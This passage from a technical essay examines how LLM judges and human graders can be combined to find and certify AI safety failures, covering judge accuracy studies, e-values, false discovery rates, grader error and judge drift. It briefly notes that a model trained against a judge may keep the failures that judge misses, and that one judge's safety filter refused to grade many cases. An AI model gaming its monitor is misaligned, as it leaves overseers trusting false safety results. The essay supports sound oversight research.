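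Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same relationship into a way to plan a study. Suppose an evaluator would need $n^*$ human grades without a judge. With one, the number needed falls as the judge scores more outputs, but never below

$$n^*(1-\rho^2).$$

For example, if $n^*$ is 200 and $\rho^2$ is 0.7, 65 human grades are enough when the judge scores 2,000 outputs, and the minimum is 60. With the $\rho^2$ of 0.37 from the scenario example, the minimum is about 125. Grading a larger share of outputs where the judge is less reliable helps a little. In Kim's calculations, it saved up to 12.9% of human grades when $\rho^2$ was 0.8 for one type of output and 0.1 for another, and barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. The evaluator has to estimate $\rho^2$ from a pilot study, and an estimate that is too high leads to too few human grades.

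Von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) show in *The RAT* how little a weak judge can add. They estimated how often a system that searches for documents before answering a question behaved properly, meaning that it answered correctly when the search succeeded and declined to answer when it failed. With 200 human-annotated cases, the 95% interval for this rate was 0.094 wide. Adding 5,000 cases scored only by the judge narrowed it to 0.080 and left the average error almost unchanged. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so about 75 more human-annotated cases would have narrowed it as much.

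The judge was gpt-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, and it accepted 43% of the system's wrong answers in this test. The result is therefore a poor guide to what current judges can do, but it shows that a large number of verdicts can't make up for a high error rate.

### How accurate are current judges?

How much human grading a judge saves in a search depends on its sensitivity and false-flag rate, and the most direct way to measure both is to have humans grade a random sample of cases. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Simulations* for conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Without seeing the judge's verdicts, clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000 and found suicide or self-harm content in six. The judge flagged all six and only five of the other 594.

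Only 6 of its 11 flags were right, which illustrates the base-rate problem from the opening section. Yet people who read just those 11 conversations would find as many cases as people who read all 600, a gain of about 55 times in cases found per conversation read. There are two reasons for caution. The judge looked for signs of risk in conversations, which may be easier than deciding whether a chatbot behaved badly, and the company that makes Ash led the study.

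*MHSafeEval* (2026) tested a judge on harmful behaviour by the model itself. Two experts assessed about 90 replies from simulated counsellors without knowing the judge's verdicts. The judge flagged 91.5% to 95.2% of the replies the experts considered harmful, and 78.7% to 93.8% of its flags were correct. These figures are high mainly because most of the replies were harmful. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.33 to 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The published rates for one comparison are consistent with nine harmless replies, five of which the judge flagged.

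The table applies the error rates from both studies to the example with 50 bad scenarios among 1,000, as if those rates held for whole scenarios.

| Source of the error rates | Sensitivity | False-flag rate | Scenarios flagged | Bad scenarios reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 5.8% | 100 | 45 |
| Stamatis and colleagues | 100% | 0.8% | 58 | 50 |
| *MHSafeEval* | 91.5% | about 56% | about 574 | 46 |

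The second and third judges find similar numbers of bad scenarios, but the third sends almost ten times as many scenarios to human graders. The 56% estimate is very rough because it rests on nine replies, but it still shows why an evaluator shouldn't choose a judge by its precision on a test set full of failures.

Judges also differ in which error they make more often. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, compared four judges with human labels. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false flags by as much as twenty to one, though adding a few worked examples to its prompt reduced the ratio to about five to one. In a search, ChatGPT's errors would mostly add to the number of outputs humans must grade, while the other judges' errors would mostly reduce statistical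 power.

Fanar's safety filter also refused to judge many cases, and it refused more often when a case contained a violation. An evaluator who dropped the refused cases would lose some of the cases most likely to be failures. Counting a refusal as a flag avoids this but requires some extra grading.

A judge's accuracy also varies with the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at identifying explicit harms such as violence. Clustered errors of this kind halved the number of discoveries in the table of judges above. Deliberate attacks on a model can also lead a judge to flag many harmless outputs. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people graded 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had flagged after such attacks, and considered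 only 1,437 harmful.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a human annotator who did not see the model's verdicts, on 185 responses in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two. Their agreement beyond chance on whether a response gave useful harmful content was 0.86. But the sample deliberately included extra unsafe responses, so this figure, like the precision in *MHSafeEval*, doesn't show how many flags would be false when failures are rare.

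Judgements about less clear-cut behaviour are harder to predict. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of how concerning a chatbot's replies were. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with theirs. By the formula of Dorner and colleagues, using a judge with that correlation to help estimate an average is at most as useful as having 1.3 times as many human grades. Two clinicians' ratings of the same reply had a correlation of only 0.41, so a second clinician would have predicted the first one's rating less well than the judge did.

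None of these studies precisely measures a judge's sensitivity when failures are rare, which determines how many failures a search will miss. The study of Ash had only six cases, so its 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. At 54%, the judge in the example would flag only 27 of the 50 bad scenarios. To show with 95% confidence that the judge's sensitivity is at least 90%, people would have to find 29 cases, and the judge would have to catch all of them. At a base rate of 1%, finding that many means reading about 2,900 random conversations.

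Grading a much smaller sample, such as 30 scenarios chosen at random from those the judge ranks low, can still reveal a large blind spot, such as the language the judge can't read in the earlier example.

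## When the human grade is wrong or the model, judge or graders change

The methods in the earlier sections treat the human grade as correct. Graders make mistakes too, and a low error rate can be enough to break a guarantee. Suppose graders catch every bad output but wrongly fail 3% of good ones. In a scenario with a true failure rate of exactly 5%, the null hypothesis is true, yet the share of outputs that graders mark as failures is

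$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.03 = 0.0785.$$

For the e-value against a failure rate of 50%, this raises the expected multiplier for each output from 1 to 1.27. After 20 outputs, the expected e-value is $1.27^{20}$, or about 119, when it should be at most 1. The next table gives the expected e-value for other grading error rates in the same scenario.

| Good outputs wrongly failed | Outputs marked as failures | Expected e-value against 50% | Expected e-value against 20% |
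|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.2 | 1.06 |
| 0.5% | 5.5% | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 5.95% | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 3% | 7.85% | 119 | 5.6 |

The e-value against 20% uses a smaller bet on each grade, so wrong grades inflate it less. An evaluator who doubts the graders therefore has a reason to prefer it.

The binomial p-value has the same problem, and it gets worse at smaller thresholds. When graders wrongly fail 3% of good outputs, four or more marked failures occur 6.7% of the time in this scenario instead of 1.6%, about four times as often. Seven or more occur 17 times as often as they should.

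The e-value remains valid if the true failure rate is at most about 2.1%, because graders with this error rate still mark no more than 5% of outputs as failures. The harmless scenarios in the running example fail 2% of the time, so they are just inside that range. Graders who miss failures reduce power but do not cause false claims.

Random querying cannot correct a wrong human grade. For example, with $\gamma$ = 0.5, an expected human e-value of 119 can produce an expected active e-value of about 60.

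### Changing the claim or the limit

One repair is to change the null hypothesis to the claim that graders who follow this rubric would mark at most 5% of the model's outputs in the scenario as failures. An output that graders wrongly fail then counts towards the rate being tested, so the original formulas are valid again. This claim is weaker, because a reader who cares about real failures has to trust the rubric and the graders.

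This repair also requires the marks within a scenario to be independent, which depends on how graders share the work. Suppose one grader in ten wrongly fails 30% of good outputs and the others never do, which again averages 3%. In a scenario with a true failure rate of 2%, if a randomly chosen grader reads each output, the marks are independent and about 4.9% of them are failures. If one grader reads all 20 outputs, there is a one in ten chance that the strict grader reads them, and that grader has a 45% chance of marking at least seven as failures. Out of 980 harmless scenarios, about 44 would then have an e-value of 2,400 or more. Evaluators should therefore spread each scenario's outputs over several graders.

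Someone who wants to make a claim about real failures can instead raise the limit. If graders wrongly fail at most a share $f$ of good outputs, a model within the 5% limit has a marked failure rate of at most $0.05 + 0.95f$. With $f$ = 3%, the evaluator tests against 7.85%. Each marked failure then multiplies the e-value by 6.4 instead of 10, so seven in 20 give an e-value of about 150 instead of 2,400. A lone discovery requires nine marked failures instead of eight. In a scenario with a true failure rate of 30%, the chance of getting enough marked failures for a lone discovery falls from 30% to 16%.

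To establish $f$, the evaluator needs a better standard than the ordinary graders, such as a panel of experts who regrade a random sample. If the experts consider 99 of those outputs good and the graders failed none of them, $f$ is below 3% at 95% confidence. The test in *Noisy but Valid* similarly allows for the judge's errors.

The limit on $f$ has to hold in every scenario that graders read, not just on average. Graders might rarely err overall but often mistake fictional violence for real threats. If the judge makes the same mistake, it will send graders many scenarios with fictional violence. The experts should therefore regrade outputs from the flagged scenarios and check each broad type of scenario separately.

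### How a p-value error passes through random querying

Suppose the human p-value is only approximately valid, so that under the null hypothesis the chance of $P \le s$ can reach $s + \varepsilon$ at any threshold $s$. For the active p-value that allows any dependence between judge and graders, the earlier proof by Xu and colleagues still works, with $\varepsilon$ added to the human part:

$$\Pr(\tilde P \le s) \le \gamma s + (1-\gamma)s + \varepsilon = s + \varepsilon.$$

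The error does not grow, because the coin's probabilities are known exactly and dividing $P$ by $1-\gamma$ only moves the threshold. The error is at most $\varepsilon$ at every threshold. If its independence assumption holds and its density is correct, the density-based version reduces the error further, multiplying it by the share of null cases it queries, since its other reports do not use $P$.

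But a small $\varepsilon$ can be large compared with the thresholds in a long list of tests. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, a 5% error rate rises to at most 5.1%. At the threshold of 0.0001 for a single discovery among 1,000 scenarios, the error rate can rise to 0.0011, eleven times the intended rate. If the null hypothesis is true in all 1,000 scenarios and their p-values are independent, the chance that at least one meets that threshold can rise from about 10% to 67%. Xu and colleagues note that their result covers single p-values and does not bound the FDR.

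Grading errors can also make $\varepsilon$ much larger than 0.001. If graders wrongly fail 3% of good outputs, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.21 in the scenario at the 5% limit, which makes the bound useless at small thresholds.

An error in the e-values has a more proportionate effect on the FDR. By the earlier proof for e-BH, if the expected e-values under the null hypothesis are at most 1.2, the FDR is at most $1.2\alpha$. Graders who wrongly fail 0.1% of good outputs could therefore raise a 10% FDR to at most about 12%. If they wrongly fail 3%, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the FDR.

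### When graders disagree

How often graders agree is a first indication of how reliable they are. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, uses objective checks, such as whether a computed value is within a tolerance. Its human raters agreed 99.8% of the time, as would two graders who each independently erred on 0.1% of cases. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared pieces of professional work and agreed with each other only 71% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and the experts erred independently, that rate would mean each was right about 82% of the time.

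Experts can disagree even more about safety. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 when raters agree no more than by chance, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists attributed their ratings to different clinical priorities, such as avoiding risk or keeping the user engaged. Their average ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so the disagreement was systematic and more ratings would not average it out.

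A narrower rubric may help. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated simulated conversations with a rubric called VERA-MH. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.77, and 0.76 when the researchers added a GPT-4o judge as another rater. *VERA-MH* (2026) attributes the agreement between clinicians and judges partly to narrower questions and a fixed order for answering them. The clinicians' and psychiatrists' studies used different material and measures, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference in their results.

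If graders have different but defensible standards, each can grade all 20 outputs in a scenario, and the evaluator can calculate a separate e-value for each grader. The smallest of these e-values tests the claim that the model fails too often by every grader's standard. Their average tests the weaker claim that it fails too often by at least one grader's standard.

A majority vote works well against independent mistakes but less well against shared ones. If each of three graders independently fails 3% of good outputs, the majority fails only 0.26% of them, and the expected e-value in the scenario at the 5% limit falls from 119 to 1.6. But if a confusing rule leads all three to fail the same 2% of good outputs, and each independently fails another 1%, the expected e-value is still about 29, even with three times as much grading.

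The majority label may also just reflect a view shared by most of the chosen graders. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared labels from two independent clinicians and the study's author on 50 answers. The clinicians agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.47. One clinician agreed with the author on 47 of the answers, so those two determined the majority label for nearly all of them. The study therefore used the two clinicians' separate labels as its main reference.

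Repeatedly checking a doubtful label can increase confidence in it even when it is wrong. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the label is correct by 4.5, and five independent approvals multiply them by more than 1,800. But if all the reviewers share a bias towards a particular wrong label, their five approvals provide almost no evidence that it is correct. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that methods which assume independent reviews can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when reviewers share such a bias. They also derive conditions under which a new label helps to distinguish a correct label from a shared bias when further reviews of the old one cannot. An evaluator who wants a second opinion should therefore ask for a new grade rather than a review of the first.

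### Failures that people and the judge both miss

When people and the judge make the same mistake, every method in the earlier sections counts it as agreement. Selective judging accepts the wrong verdict, the estimate of the overall failure rate omits the failure, and random querying sends the output to graders who pass it. More grades from the same people cannot reveal the mistake.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 3,957 questions with reliable reference answers, on topics such as deception and unsafe actions by agents. Committees of three people answered 62.5% correctly and Claude Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. Both were wrong on 22% of questions, compared with the 13% we would expect if their errors were independent, and this gap is more relevant than the error rates themselves. The error rates are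 probably too high for experts with a clear rubric, because Shi and colleagues chose tasks that models find hard and recruited online raters.

Errors do not always overlap this much. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared an AI system with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management research pitches. Both were wrong on 22.5% of the pitches, close to the 21.7% expected if their errors were independent.

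People are still likely to catch more of a judge's mistakes than a second model would. In Shi and colleagues' study, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. The gap was wider in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which tested whether people and models could recognise synthetic legal evidence. The correlation between who was right about each image was 0.26 to 0.34 for people and individual models, and 0.66 to 0.84 for pairs of models. Shi and colleagues also found that people who had help from a model corrected fewer of its errors, which is another reason to hide the judge's verdict from graders.

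Disagreement between two judges can help the evaluator decide which outputs need a second human grade. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, reports that human graders disagreed on 27% of the answers where two judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate where the judges agreed. But the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, so their agreement does not show that an answer is right. To look for failures that everyone misses, the evaluator needs an outside check, such as mixing in outputs in which an expert has planted a failure.

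### A new model, prompt mix or judge

Reusing a calibrated judge on a new model or prompt set saves human grading, but it can fail even if the judge has not changed. When 2% of outputs are bad, the judge in the opening example is wrong about 0.2% of the outputs it clears, so an evaluator could certify an error rate below 1%. If 10% of a new model's outputs are bad, the judge is wrong about 1.2% of those it clears, which is above the certified limit.

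Lee and colleagues show that the correction using the judge's error rates remains unbiased when the proportions of good and bad outputs change, provided the judge treats each kind as it did before. Methods that assume a fixed chance of failure among flagged outputs become biased under the same change. The table compares reusing old calibration grades with building a list of failures from fresh human grades, using either random querying or the filter.

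| What changes | List from fresh human grades | Old confidence threshold | Old judge error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures become more common | Valid | Can fail | Valid |
| The judge's error rates change | Valid, but power may fall | Can fail | Can fail |
| Graders become stricter | Claims follow the new standard | Bound follows the old standard | Estimate follows the old standard |

The second row matters because a judge's error rates often change with the model being tested. In *CulturalRiddles*, two judges both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. The judges were most lenient towards the strongest models, which developers are also most likely to test next. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that safety judges' agreement with people varied with both the model and the type of attack.

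A more capable judge does not necessarily solve this. An earlier section described how Mistral Large was much less accurate on one model's biology answers than on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* repeated the test with a newer judge, Gemma 4 31B. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On this measure, Gemma scored 0.53 on one model's biology answers and 0.18 on the other's, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 in mathematics.

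Replacing the judge can have equally uneven effects. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges with reference labels, including human preferences, before and after upgrades. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. On another dataset, PandaLM, the smallest Qwen3 judge scored 78% and one almost 20 times its size scored 77%. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between successive MiniMax releases, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

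Average accuracy can also hide a change in which cases the judge ranks highest. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave the same machine-learning research proposals to old and new versions of three judges. After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of its top 30% changed. The gap between its scores for sound and flawed proposals fell from 0.73 to 0.24 standard deviations. The new Qwen and Gemma versions separated sound from flawed proposals better than the old ones, but more than a third of their top 30% still changed.

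Suppose an evaluator used a judge like the new Mistral version to choose 100 of 1,000 scenarios for grading. Most scores would be tied, so the choice would be close to random. In the earlier example with 50 bad scenarios, reported failures would fall from about 20 towards the 2 that random selection finds. The FDR would stay under control because the claims are based on new human grades of the outputs under test. This is the main advantage of random querying and the filter over a reused calibration.

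Even a result based on fresh grades gives no guarantee about later versions of the model. If the developer updates the model after ten of the 20 outputs, the e-value is still valid for the null hypothesis that neither version exceeds the 5% limit. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that at least one of the two versions exceeds the limit.

### Recalibration, weighting and random audits

Defenders of calibrated judges can reply that recalibrating costs less than grading the flagged scenarios in every evaluation. After a change, people can grade a new random sample, which the evaluator can use to set a new threshold or estimate new error rates. Even a small sample can improve the judge's scores. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a small set of human labels to fit a statistical model that adjusts a judge's scores towards human ratings, and this improved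 agreement for six judges on two benchmarks. Better scores help the evaluator choose what people grade, but certifying an error rate still requires the larger samples described earlier.

Adjusting the scores is not enough if the judge now ranks cases differently. Zhang and Yang found that a single rule for converting old scores to new ones corrected the average but removed less than 8% of the differences on individual proposals. They recommend testing a new version with about 200 judge calls on reference cases of known quality. If all its scores have moved together, the evaluator can recalibrate. If the ranking has changed, the evaluator should rescore every case, or stop using the judge if it no longer separates good cases from bad ones. A fall in accuracy alone is a poor guide to this decision. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) found only a weak relationship between the size of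 a judge's accuracy gap in a new domain and how much recalibration helped, although many of its reference labels were generated automatically.

If only the mix of prompts has changed, the evaluator can reweight the old grades. Suppose agent tasks made up 20% of the calibration sample but make up 50% of the new outputs. Each agent case has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and every other case has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Because the weights are uneven, 250 old grades give only about as much precision as 160 new ones. Reweighting assumes that the judge is as reliable as before within each type of task, and it cannot cover a type missing from the old sample.

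Continuing random audits need no such assumption, because the evaluator sets the selection probabilities, as Kim notes. People keep grading a small random sample of outputs, including ones the judge has cleared. If the error rate among cleared outputs has risen to 5%, a weekly audit of 50 of them has a 92% chance of containing an error. If the rate has risen only to 1.2%, as in the example above, the chance is 44%, so small changes take longer to detect.

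Audits of cleared outputs are especially important when a developer has trained the model against the judge, because training may have removed the failures the judge detects and left those it misses.

Random audits can also reveal changes in the graders if they include some outputs from earlier rounds. The evaluator can mix these in without telling the graders which they are, then compare the new grades with the old ones. If graders now fail more of the same outputs, part of any rise in the measured failure rate comes from the graders rather than the model.
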